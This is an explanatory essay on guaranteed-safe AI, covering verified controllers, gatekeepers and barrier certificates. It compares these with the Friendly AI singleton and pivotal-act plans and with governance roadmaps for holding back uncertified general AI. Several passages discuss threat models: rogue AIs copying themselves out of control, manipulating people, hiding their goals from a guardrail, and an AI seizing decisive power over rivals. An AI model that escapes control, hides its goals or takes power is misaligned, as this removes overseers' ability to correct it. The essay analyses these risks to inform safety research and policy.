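# Guaranteed-safe AI and the problem of restraining unverified general AI

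## What does guaranteed-safe AI promise, and what does it leave uncontrolled?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a mathematical guarantee about its effects on the world, usually an upper bound on the probability that it causes some carefully defined harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family. Several of its seventeen authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, already had research programmes of this kind.

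Dalrymple and colleagues start from the standard that society applies to aircraft and nuclear power stations, whose makers have to show in advance that the failure rate is low enough. AI developers mostly rely on testing instead. They run a model on a set of questions, ask skilled people to provoke it into misbehaving (red-teaming), and release it if they find nothing too bad. Testing finds faults, but it cannot establish an upper limit on how many remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the situation with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before a better theory of structures cut the rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade.

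Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, has a programme to build such systems. In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set the goal of a working demonstration in at least one narrow field, with others to follow. Under this domain-by-domain part of the plan, each field gets its own certified system, and nobody launches a single general one.

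A guarantee of this kind needs three components:

- a **world model**, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions change its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which is a mathematical description of the effects that people are willing to accept;
- a **verifier**, which is a procedure for checking that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. Ideally it yields a proof certificate, a record that anyone can check by machine.

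Formally, a policy π is the rule by which the AI picks its next action from what it has seen and done so far. The world model m gives, for every state and action, a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It uses a set because nobody can defend exact probabilities for some things, such as what a particular person will do, and the verifier then has to check every distribution in the set. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a range that society has agreed to permit. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0, no quantitative guarantee, to 10, a proof short enough for a person to read and check, and regard only grades 8 and above as strong.

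### An AI that balances a grid

An electricity grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment and keep voltage and frequency within narrow limits. Grid balancing is first on Dalrymple's list of possible early demonstrations, and ARIA is funding a project on it at Oxford. Over the next decade Britain will have to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to its grid, too many for one control room to direct. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* proposes many small AI controllers that learn by trial and error to work together, and says the industry has not adopted them because they lack safety guarantees. The project aims to give grid operators confidence in such controllers (University of Oxford, 2025). A certified controller on a live network is still some way off; the outputs the project lists for 2026 are two control methods, one for large populations of household devices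 and one for using AI data centres to steady the grid's frequency.

To build a guaranteed-safe controller for a power grid, engineers would first write a world model with AI help. It consists of equations for the lines, generators and batteries, and ranges for what they cannot predict exactly, such as demand, weather and rooftop solar output. The specification might be that voltage and frequency stay within limits except with some tiny probability, which Dalrymple and colleagues want set through public deliberation if possible. A powerful AI would then search for a controller that can run the grid and a proof that the controller meets the specification.

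The *gatekeeper* sits between that AI and the grid, and checks the AI's output against the specification before it can affect the grid. If the proof fails, the controller never operates the grid. The powerful AI can stay a black box because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. This asymmetry makes the scheme attractive because it lets the operator use the ingenuity of an AI that the operator has no reason to trust.

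This approach also avoids a limitation of today's methods. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), formal verification gives a 100 per cent guarantee if its assumptions hold, but nobody can yet use it to give strong assurances about how the most advanced models behave. The grid example doesn't require such assurances, because the proof is about the controller, which can be much smaller than those models.

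When something looks wrong at run time, an operator cannot just turn off a system that is balancing the grid, nor can a passenger turn off a self-driving car on the motorway. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask for a trustworthy backup. Control engineers have a standard arrangement for this, the simplex architecture, in which a simple backup controller can override a more capable one. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that this architecture is already widely used.

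Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, built a small version of the whole thing in simulation. Their microgrid had a solar unit, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the solar unit's voltage, which had to stay within 3 per cent of 0.48 kilovolts, and the fallback was a droop controller, a simple device that power engineers have used for a long time. The proof took the form of a *barrier certificate*. This is a function h of the grid's state that is negative in every unsafe state and zero or positive everywhere else, and that satisfies

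dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0

while the fallback is in charge, where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. When h falls to zero, its rate of change cannot be negative, so h never crosses into the unsafe region. Every 3.2 milliseconds a decision module estimated what h would be one step later if the neural network had its way, and subtracted the largest error the estimate could contain. If the result was zero or less, the droop controller took over. The module also switched whenever the grid came too near the edge of the range in which the error bound was valid.

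With the microgrid connected to the main grid, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller. The researchers then replaced the neural network with a controller designed to keep pushing the voltage up. The module took over after 127.4 steps on average, about nine milliseconds before the voltage would have exceeded its limit at 130.2 steps. Because the module intervenes so late, the operator loses very little performance to unnecessary caution.

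But the certificate covers only the droop controller. Damare and colleagues proved nothing about the neural network, and the system is safe because it takes control away from the network in time. The proof also depends on equations that model the system. The researchers compared these with a more detailed industrial simulator and found average voltage differences between 0.04 and 0.12 per cent, which is reassuring, though the simulator is also a model.

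A guarantee is in this sense *relative to a model*. If the model is wrong, the proof is still valid, but it describes a grid that differs from the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a perfect proof over n steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At one step every 3.2 milliseconds, an hour contains 1,125,000 steps, so an error rate of one in a million per step leaves an assured probability of only about 32 per cent for that hour. At one in a billion, the figure is 99.9 per cent for an hour and about 44 per cent for a month. These are lower bounds, and the real odds may be much better, since a wrong model need not lead to a broken limit. Still, they show why the designers want monitors that compare the model with incoming data, and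 why they suggest certifying a controller for a limited period and renewing the certificate only after a fresh check.

People disagree about whether anyone can write good enough models and specifications for messier fields than this one. For the rest of this section, we assume they can.

### What the certificate does not reach

The grid AI now runs with a valid certificate, a sound model and a tested fallback. Then another developer, perhaps in another country, releases a powerful general AI with no certificate.

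The grid's certificate does not cover the rival AI. The verifier computed ψ(π, m), where π is the grid controller's policy, so the rival AI can enter the calculation only through m, as part of the environment. Engineers could model an attacker with certain powers and prove that the grid stays within limits anyway. That guarantee would be useful, but it would cover only the grid's response to one class of attack, and the attacker could still try something else. The ARIA programme did not begin with outside attackers. Dalrymple wrote that its specifications should concentrate on harm "from within the system itself".

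There are three quite different ways in which the uncertified system can defeat the plan.

The most obvious is **direct harm**. ARIA (2025) points out that power grids, water systems and air traffic control once ran over dedicated wires and now use the internet. Meanwhile, general AI puts sophisticated cyberattacks within reach of more people. An attacker who can open circuit breakers remotely can cause a blackout even if the certified controller chooses the right action at every step. The grid's certificate also offers no protection against someone using general AI to design a pathogen.

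**Commercial displacement** can happen without malice, if customers buy the uncertified system because it is cheaper, more capable, or ready two years earlier. Dalrymple says safety does not matter unless the safe system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". The applications area, a third of the programme's structure, exists to answer the objection that the economy will adopt mainstream AI and ignore the certified kind. This worry is probably weakest for the grid, since grid operators are holding back from AI because it lacks guarantees, and a certificate would help to sell it. The worry is stronger for products whose buyers get the benefits while others bear the risk.

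Another problem is **pressure to abandon certification**, which acts on developers, while displacement acts on their customers. A company that spends a year auditing its world model while a rival releases a product will be tempted to drop the certificate, or to narrow the specification until the proof becomes easy. Dalrymple and colleagues call the cost of a safety measure a "safety tax", and accept that a high tax encourages developers to cut corners. They argue that guaranteed-safe methods may spread this cost over time, because checking each new system should take little work once good specifications and verification tools exist. This is plausible in the long run but less reassuring at the start, when the first developers have to build those specifications and tools and a race would most tempt them to skip the work.

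Displacement and direct harm need different remedies. Requiring grid operators to buy only certified controllers would address displacement in that market and much of the pressure on the developers who serve it. It would not prevent direct harm, because an attacker can cause that without selling a controller to anyone. Preventing direct harm requires stopping the dangerous system from existing or getting loose, or making its attacks fail.

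Dalrymple and colleagues, who proposed the approach, acknowledge that AI safety is partly a societal problem and that solving the technical part is "not sufficient if the solutions are not globally implemented". They concentrate on the technical part and refer readers to six other works for the politics, including a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a paper on computing power and the governance of AI. This is a reasonable division of labour for a technical paper, but it leaves a gap in the plan. The gap is easy to miss because they also argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers *should* have to prove their systems safe. Someone would have to be able to enforce that duty on every developer who matters.

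The approach is also deliberately limited in scope. Nora Ammann, who coordinated work on the paper with Ben Goldhaber, set out the limits in 2025. The approach targets AI more capable than the systems that can substantially help a malicious person do large-scale harm, including AI that might manipulate the people who talk to it, copy itself out of its developer's control or improve itself. It stops short of AI that could discover new physical principles by computation alone and exploit them. Within that range, it suits fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids, supply chains and some research and development. It is much less suited to fields that depend on what particular individuals do, and Ammann does not consider it a promising way to build a safe chatbot, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification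 of safety. Ammann argues that the approach deserves serious investment, but explicitly does not claim that it cures all AI risk. Extending it more broadly would mean repeating the same workflow in one field after another.

These limits are sensible, and they make the gap wider than it first appears. If nobody can write a specification for an open-ended assistant, then every general assistant is uncertified, including those of the most careful companies, and will stay so however well the grid project goes. A world that used only guaranteed-safe AI would have to do without general assistants above the danger threshold, and their developers would have to agree to this or be forced to comply.

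So the plan depends on holding back the systems without certificates, but its technical work does not establish who or what will do this, or for how long. A generation earlier, the planners of Friendly AI expected their own first AI to do it. The newer roadmaps rely on law, control of computing hardware and agreements between states. The length of time matters as much as the means, because holding rivals back for fifteen years is a very different task from doing it for two. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gave fifteen years as the upper limit for reaching the point where certified systems could defend humanity against rogue ones. By May 2026 ARIA had concluded that AI was advancing faster than that thesis assumed, and that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely.

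## How did the planners of Friendly AI expect rival projects to be stopped?

The planners expected their own AI to stop rival projects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the plan's main author, worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that hoped to build Friendly AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as AI that benefits people, does not harm them, and keeps behaving this way however intelligent it becomes.

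Under the plan, a project gives an AI good goals and makes sure that they survive as the AI rewrites its own code. The AI improves itself until it is far ahead of every human organisation, then prevents anyone else from launching a dangerous AI. Restraint follows from technical success, so nobody has to arrange it beforehand and no government has to agree to it.

### From stable goals to a singleton

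Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, divided the technical work into keeping the AI's goal fixed through every change to its code, choosing a good goal, and specifying the goal so that the AI does not wipe out humanity in pursuing it. He thought keeping a goal fixed was fairly straightforward in theory and specifying it was the hard part. For example, an AI that had learned to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He proposed that the goal be, roughly, whatever people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together.

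A proof that the goal never changes gives no protection if the goal is wrong. Yudkowsky listed near-certain, deductive self-improvement towards a badly chosen goal among the ways to exterminate the human species. Guaranteed-safe AI has the same weakness, but a bad specification for a grid controller endangers only one grid.

The lead was supposed to come from self-improvement. An AI that understood how proteins fold could order custom DNA from commercial laboratories, have it turned into proteins, and use those to start building molecular machines. In the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) returned to this scenario and guessed that the process might take about a week. He admitted that this was speculation. The plan needed the AI to find some fast way to act on the physical world, though not necessarily this one, so that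 rivals would have no time to respond.

In 2001, Yudkowsky called what might follow the "Sysop Scenario", after the system operator who runs a computer network. The AI would become something like an operating system for the solar system. People could do as they liked with the matter they owned, but if they tried, say, to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house or to launch a hostile AI, they would get an error message.

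His reason was that if many developers each build a powerful AI, someone will eventually build an aggressive one, even if nearly all the AIs are good, just as anyone who turns over enough cards will reach the ace of spades. Building more good AIs does not help unless one of them can stop others from being built.

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls such an arrangement a singleton, its general term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it controls the main features of its territory, such as taxation. An agency that got far enough ahead through a breakthrough in AI could become one by using its technology to stop others from catching up. A world government or a dictatorship would also count, and so might a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. A singleton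 does not have to interfere much, and Bostrom imagined a superintelligent one that enforced a few background conditions and that its inhabitants hardly noticed.

In the 2001 text, the AI, not its programmers, decides whether to become a Sysop, and it becomes one only if it predicts good results. Yudkowsky named some possible facts that would count against becoming one, such as that no single entity can be trusted with power. So he was predicting that a good and sufficiently powerful AI would provide a means of restraint, not strictly designing one himself.

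### Everyone, most people or one group

The 2008 chapter sorts plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate:

- A **unanimous** strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses.
- A **majoritarian** strategy needs most people in some large group, such as voters or countries, to go along, and can survive a few who do not.
- A **local** strategy needs only one group with enough talent, will and money for a particular task.

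Friendly AI was a local strategy because the group had to get its AI right only "in one place and one time, not every time everywhere". It was still difficult because the group had to succeed at the first attempt, before anyone built an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky thought ordinary politics looked worse because raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, is far easier than changing the politics of the whole world, and a political movement needs decades of work and some luck.

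Yudkowsky had objected to plans that need unanimity since 2001, when he replied to the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up its most dangerous technologies. Joy kept writing that "we" must do this, and Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" existed. If humanity could jointly decide not to develop AI, he argued, it could more easily decide to end world hunger. The United States and most other countries might adopt a ban, but computers would keep getting cheaper, bringing AI within reach of the countries that had refused, then of smaller groups, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement. He said that anyone who thought a worldwide ban possible should first try it on nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. He also expected a ban to put the developers who cared least about safety in the lead.

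Much of this argument depends on how available computing power is. The lone hacker becomes a threat only if the chips needed to build a dangerous AI are cheap and easy to get, and Yudkowsky took it for granted that nobody could prevent that. The newer roadmaps rely partly on controlling computing hardware, which is incompatible with his assumption.

Yudkowsky did not expect much from regulation short of a ban either. He thought no law could both guarantee a Friendly AI and be checkable by a court. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code in cleanly separated parts. Programmers who do not understand the idea would write code that only looks modular. Proof certificates partly answer this objection, because a regulator could demand one and check it by machine, but they would not stop a developer who never applies for one.

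The newer programme involves tasks at several points on Yudkowsky's scale. Building a certified grid controller is a local task, because one well-funded team can do it. Getting most grid operators and drug suppliers to use certified systems is majoritarian, and it doesn't matter much if a few of them are slow. Holding back unverified general AI is close to unanimous, because a single release might be enough for a catastrophe. It is not quite unanimous, since only those able to build such a system have to hold back, and a majority of states might force the rest to comply.

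One argument in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter poses a problem for the newer programme. He concluded that capped AIs, which deliberately stay below some level of ability, "cancel out of the equation" if they can neither defeat uncapped AIs nor prevent people from building them. A certified grid controller is more or less a capped AI. It may be very useful, but installing a thousand more would not make anyone less likely to build a dangerous uncapped AI. The newer programme avoids this problem only if certified systems can eventually defend people against uncapped AIs, or if something else restrains those AIs.

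### What took the place of governance

Without laws or treaties to stop rivals, the plan could work only if a careful project was first, was far enough ahead, and got its AI right before launch.

Being first would be hard for a small non-profit. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* raises the question of why Yudkowsky thought an organisation like MIRI could beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he said that "what happens when the government tries to develop AI is nothing", though he allowed that this might change over the next few decades. In 2001 he also trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle safety well, but he had no way to ensure this.

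The lead also had to be long enough to leave time for checking. Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent", in which an AI that begins to improve too fast stops and waits for its programmers. If the AI normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, a counter might suspend self-improvement after 50,000 that nobody has reviewed, and shut the AI down at 51,000. But waiting uses up the lead. Let L be the project's lead over its nearest careless rival, c the time it spends on checks, and g the time its AI then needs to become able to stop others. The plan works only if

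L > c + g.

Yudkowsky wanted the extra work of making an AI safe to be small compared with the usual differences in speed between projects. He expected it to take at most a tenth of the effort that went into the rest of the AI, so a careful project would not fall far behind. The exception was if developers had enough computing power to breed an AI by a kind of directed evolution. Safety would then become the larger part of the work, and a project that skipped it would win. In that case, he thought humanity might survive ten leading competitors, but not a hundred.

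The plan also assumed that g was small. In *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a well-behaved singleton may be better than many agents locked in constant defence and deterrence. A comment on the essay describes Hanson as confident that superintelligence would be like any other technology and would not be winner-take-all. If Hanson was right, the leading AI might never be able to stop the others. Yudkowsky thought a sharp jump in intelligence was the most likely outcome, but not certain. If there were no such jump, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to making most AIs Friendly. That is a majoritarian strategy, and it would involve the politics he had hoped to avoid.

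Finally, the AI had to be right before launch, because the decision to launch it would never come up for renewal as a grid controller's certificate would. In the 2004 plan, the programmers at some point make a last decision that sets the AI "irrevocably in motion", after which they have no special say. In a draft of the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) used civil engineers as the model. They cannot predict how much weight every possible structure will bear, but they can design a bridge that they know will carry 30 tons.

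Yudkowsky wanted an AI's makers to verify that it was significantly better than they were at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. He also considered a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He was not sure that the finished theory would call for one. The programmers could switch the AI off until the launch, and he would have allowed them about three attempts at defining its goal.

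Bostrom explained why a mistake in creating a singleton would be much worse than an ordinary political mistake. If a state goes bad, some of its people can leave, and other states can overtake it or intervene. Under a singleton, people would have nowhere else to go and there would be no other states to overtake it or intervene, and once formed it might be stable forever.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky and others later described a way to stop rival projects without a full singleton, called a *pivotal act*. This is a drastic action, carried out with a powerful AI, that prevents other people from deploying an unsafe one. According to *What are "pivotal acts"?*, the purpose is to give researchers enough time to completely solve AI alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what people intend. The hope is that an AI built for one limited action is easier to align than one that has to look after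 the whole future. Dalrymple's related aim is to end the acute risk period, the years in which any one of several developers could cause a catastrophe with AI.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that if other projects keep running after the first safe AI exists, one of them will probably build an unsafe AI that causes human extinction. But Critch does not agree that the first group should therefore use its AI to destroy other developers' hardware. In the argument's premise about "the group" allowing those projects to continue, Critch would replace "the group" with "the world". *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* adds that a laboratory intending to burn everyone's chips will frighten other laboratories into trying to build the AI first. The singleton plan has the same problem, because it depends on a long lead, which rivals who take the plan seriously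 have good reason to shorten.

### One complete success or no bad failure

If stopping rival projects is the world's job, as Critch suggests, then restraint is again a matter of politics. Both plans are vulnerable to a careless rival at the start, when no AI is yet protecting anyone. Under the older plan, everyone has to be careful until the Friendly AI takes control, whereas under the newer one they have to be careful until certified systems are widespread and strong enough to withstand an unverified one.

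Suppose that n developers are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each independently has a chance p of doing so in any given year. The probability of getting through T years is then

(1 − p)ⁿᵀ.

If each of ten developers has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance that none does is 82 per cent over two years but only 22 per cent over fifteen. With a hundred developers, it is 13 per cent over two years. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and real developers' chances are not independent, because they copy and provoke one another. But the calculation shows why the newer plan is so sensitive to delay, and why the number of capable developers matters as much as how careful they are on average.

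The older plan works only if one group succeeds completely at an irreversible launch. The newer plan can still work after a failed proof, a late project or a badly modelled grid, but only if every developer capable of causing a catastrophe avoids doing so while certified systems spread.

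## What do the guaranteed-safe roadmaps say will hold unverified systems back?

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI published six major roadmaps between 2022 and 2025. All six depend on somebody outside the technical project to hold other developers back for a while, usually through laboratories agreeing to wait or governments making them wait. The roadmaps differ on how much of this job verified technology could eventually take over.

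### A coalition and its defensive AI

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* is the earliest roadmap, which Dalrymple wrote in 2022 and posted under the name davidad. It is his answer to a question from an earlier essay on what he called the Neorealist Success Model: which strategy for building AI would help people "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating risks worse than the ones they already face?

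Dalrymple proposed a much larger version of the workflow that ARIA later funded. The world model would cover everything that matters for preventing a catastrophe, and many stakeholders would set the specification and decide together whether to deploy the resulting policy. Kolly and Segerie explained the plan at length in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), after discussing it with Dalrymple. They expected the deployed policy to carry out a drastic "pivotal process", such as nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot.

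After deployment, verified AI would restrain unverified systems, as a Friendly AI would have done. Dalrymple gave his version the narrower job of holding off catastrophe while people worked on a more ambitious kind of alignment, and the founding coalition might limit it to some number of decades. Its specification would mostly list things to prevent, without trying to capture all of human values. He compared this to protecting someone's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, which you can do without understanding music. He was optimistic that such a list could keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. Kolly and Segerie thought it could be risky to rely on one for decades.

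Before the defensive AI is deployed, developers have to hold back by agreement. Dalrymple judged an AI strategy by whether roughly a weighted majority of the decision-makers who matter would, if well informed, prefer it to the alternatives by their own standards. Relying on such a majority is a majoritarian strategy in Yudkowsky's sense, and Dalrymple thought that any strategy failing the test would need unrealistic political victories. But until the defensive AI is running, the plan contains nothing to stop the minority who disagree.

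According to Kolly and Segerie, the plan would require the major laboratories to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power. Only an AI close to AGI (artificial general intelligence, which can do nearly all the mental work that people do) could help write so large a world model, so the laboratories would have to stop just short of what they were racing to build. Kolly and Segerie concluded that the plan could fail rapidly if AGI came early or if some of the major laboratories refused to stop.

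In an answer he contributed to the same post, Dalrymple admitted that the architecture "does not directly address the governance of AI R&D", but he expected it to help. He thought leaders would join a coalition more readily if they had a good account of how its members would govern the result. Different companies are also good at different parts of the architecture, so the project could resemble the International Space Station more than the Manhattan Project. This argument works only on leaders who believe they might cause a catastrophe even if they win the race, and he thought many already believed this. Under the post's timetable, laboratories would formally agree in late 2024 or 2025, and by 2028 at the latest, to invest more in the approach, and there would be an international consortium by 2029.

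If one of the technical assumptions turned out to be false, davidad wrote, people would discover this before deployment, and the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That may be true of the project itself, but the coalition would have used up its pause on the failed attempt, and there would be no defensive AI when the next careless developer appeared.

### Chips that run only proven code

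In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) saw little sign that the AI regulations then in draft would withstand competitive pressure. They also worried about open models, which anyone can download and run. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, somebody leaked it within a week. They wrote that "normal political or corporate processes cannot stop these problems".

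Tegmark and Omohundro's remedy starts with *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. *Provably compliant hardware* would run a program only after checking that its proof is valid. Someone who downloaded an open model and removed its safeguards would then have no powerful machine to run it on. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted a global industry standard that required every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in this check.

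They compared this with drug approval, in which a company has to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug. A drug company could break the rules and risk a court case, but a compliant chip would make breaking them physically impossible. They also proposed building such checks into DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories. A terrorist who wanted to release an AI-designed virus by drone would then face separate barriers when designing the virus, ordering the DNA and launching the drones.

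The work would begin with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, then move to the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and the factories' supply chains. Tegmark and Omohundro pointed out that whoever controls the chip sector can also limit how fast frontier AI advances.

This is the closest that any of the six roadmaps comes to restraint by technology alone, and it has no end date. But governments would have to impose the standard on every maker of powerful hardware, and a government that refused could let its factories keep making chips that run any program. Tegmark and Omohundro turned to hardware because they distrusted normal politics, but only politics can produce the worldwide mandate their hardware needs. They recognized part of this problem, warning that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence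 captures its own government.

To resist attacks on its hardware, the device would use sensors to detect tampering and then erase its cryptographic keys. An attacker could therefore destroy the machine but not take it over. However, an attacker might set off the sensors on purpose to disable machines.

### An agreement that certificates make possible

When Dalrymple wrote ARIA's thesis in 2024, he dropped the single defensive AI and left out compulsory hardware too. Dalrymple called the relevant passage an "aspirational theory of change". The aim was to "catalyse a global scientific consensus" on four points:

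- there is a "feasible R&D pathway" that uses frontier AI "only via assemblages that provide quantitative safety guarantees";
- one eventual use of these assemblages is "defending humanity against potential future rogue AIs", well enough to reduce the risk to an acceptable level;
- developers could reach this milestone in under 15 years, after which it would be safe to "unleash the full potential of superhuman AI agents";
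- the pathway would bring "enough economic dividends along the way", meaning more than 5 per cent of the potential value of unconstrained AI.

He wrote that this consensus would create "a new, cooperative Nash equilibrium", in which every player cooperates and none would gain by being the only one to stop. The players could then "agree to follow this pathway". He supported the claim with a simple two-player game, under "some plausible modelling assumptions".

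The programme sought a voluntary agreement. It planned to develop and demonstrate the technology, which would change what governments and companies believed about their options. Its theory of change does not cover the case where a major player sees the demonstration and still refuses to agree.

Cooperation depends on what the players believe about all four points, as well as on the facts. A pathway that took ten years wouldn't help if the leaders of one large country thought it would take thirty. The last two points also determine how much players give up by cooperating. At Dalrymple's limits, they would forgo up to 95 per cent of what unconstrained AI might earn them, for almost fifteen years, though he hoped for much better terms. Still, to wait that long, players would need to be very worried about accidents or very confident that the others were waiting too.

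Certificates are supposed to supply some of that confidence. Dalrymple wanted the programme's modelling language and proof checker to be open source, partly because he imagined them as the platform for a "global assurance mechanism", which a patchwork of patents would hinder. Each party could use the mechanism to check certificates from the others' AI systems and confirm that those systems complied with internationally agreed norms.

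Such checks are better than a promise, but each certificate covers only the system that carries it. Inspectors could confirm that the certificates for a rival government's grid controllers and drug supply were valid and still not know whether that government was training an uncertified AI elsewhere. To rule that out, they would need to account for the computing power that could train one, which certificates do not cover.

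Dalrymple also wanted the machine-learning part of the programme, which would produce the certified systems, to stay secret at first because it would make AI easier to misuse. He planned to share information with partner institutions abroad and listed joint workshops, research visits and working groups as other ways to cooperate. He particularly had in mind countries whose citizens Britain exempts from security vetting for sensitive research, a group that includes the United States but not China. Allies are a sensible place to start, though they need a certificate less than other countries do to trust Britain.

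### National standards for tool AI

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark went back to ordinary regulation. He argued against the "entente" strategy, which he attributed to the RAND Corporation and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under that strategy, a coalition of democracies develops powerful AI quickly, denies its adversaries chips, and uses its lead to make them accept its terms. Tegmark called this a suicide race because he thought both sides would lose if either built AGI before anyone knew how to control it.

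He proposed instead that each country allow "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, as long as it meets national safety standards. AGI would be on hold, as a drug is until the FDA approves it. The standard would be quantitative, like those for jet engines, which must have less than a 0.0001 per cent chance of failure per hour, and nuclear reactors, which must have less than a 0.0001 per cent chance of meltdown per year. Because uncontrollable AGI could do so much damage, the rules would cover its development as well as its sale, as existing rules do for biological research that could start a pandemic.

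Tegmark expected countries to adopt these standards out of self-interest, as they did with drugs and aircraft, and to harmonise them afterwards. Once the United States and China each had standards, they would have reason to join in "strong-arming the rest of the world", so that companies could not escape to countries with weak or corrupt governments. He thought AGI that humanity could control would be worth the wait, even if it took "another couple of decades".

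The comparison with drugs is limited because a country that regulates drugs protects its own patients even if its neighbours sell unsafe ones, while a country that holds back on AGI is still exposed to whatever its neighbours release. Holding back alone is in a country's interest only if AGI would be a disaster for whoever builds it, which Tegmark believes it would be. A government that thinks it could control AGI, or that fears a rival's dictatorship more than an accident, will see AGI as worth building. One commenter on the essay saw a central crux in whether losing control to AI would be worse than living permanently under authoritarian rule. Another objected that countries can win only by reaching an agreement, which is much harder than simply not racing, and pointed to the poor record of treaties on nuclear weapons and the climate.

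Under the ban, a company would need something like a certificate to bring AGI to market, which gives developers a strong incentive to work on guarantees. But the ban has to be in place first, because it creates that incentive.

### An AI that explains and does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed to remove the danger by building a *Scientist AI*, which has no goals of its own and takes no actions. One part generates theories to explain the data, and the other uses them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The estimates should get closer to the correct values as computing power grows, so any guarantee is exact only with unlimited computing power.

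Like Tegmark, Bengio and colleagues saw a race that may end badly for everyone. They cited an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about ten quadrillion dollars, nearly a century of world output at its 2023 level. They concluded that "the only solution to such tragic 'games' is global coordination". They hoped coordination would be easier if people could get many of AI's benefits safely. For example, if a Scientist AI can suggest hypotheses and experiments for new medicines, governments have less to lose by restricting AI agents.

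Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that someone could easily turn Scientist AI into the kind of agent they feared. A user could ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. They wrote that technical solutions alone cannot deal with such risks, and called for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties. In this respect, a successful Scientist AI would make restraint more necessary, because it would give careless developers a better starting point for building agents.

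The Scientist AI proposal does not specify how long governments should hold AI agents back. Because it is uncertain when agents will become dangerous, the proposal aims for "anytime preparedness", which means always having the best protection that research can offer so far. In the short term, this is a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing model. The guardrail would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action will do harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. Later, a full Scientist AI trained from scratch would do the same job with stronger assurances.

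They also offered the guardrail as a defense if restraint fails and somebody builds powerful agents anyway. It has to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, and they were not sure that it would be enough against an agent that hides its goals. It also protects people only from agents whose operators install it. As a last resort against a rogue system with no guardrail, they suggested that a safe superintelligent agent "may be necessary to defend humanity", a proposal similar to the protector that the planners of Friendly AI had wanted to build first. They did not know whether anyone could build such an agent safely, and wanted to use the Scientist AI to find out.

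### Caps on computing power

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave the most detailed account of restraint in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he argued that governments have to stop companies from building AGI and that international agreements have to stop governments from doing so. He mainly proposed to limit the amount of computing used for a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps).

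Under Aguirre's proposal, developers would report the computing used for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Governments would ban training a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, which was more than anyone had used when Aguirre wrote, and running one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Below these caps, developers of AI that combined high autonomy, generality and capability would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm it caused even without proof of carelessness. A licensing agency would require more evidence for more capable systems, and the most capable would need quantitative safety guarantees before development could begin. Controls built into the chips would help enforce these rules.

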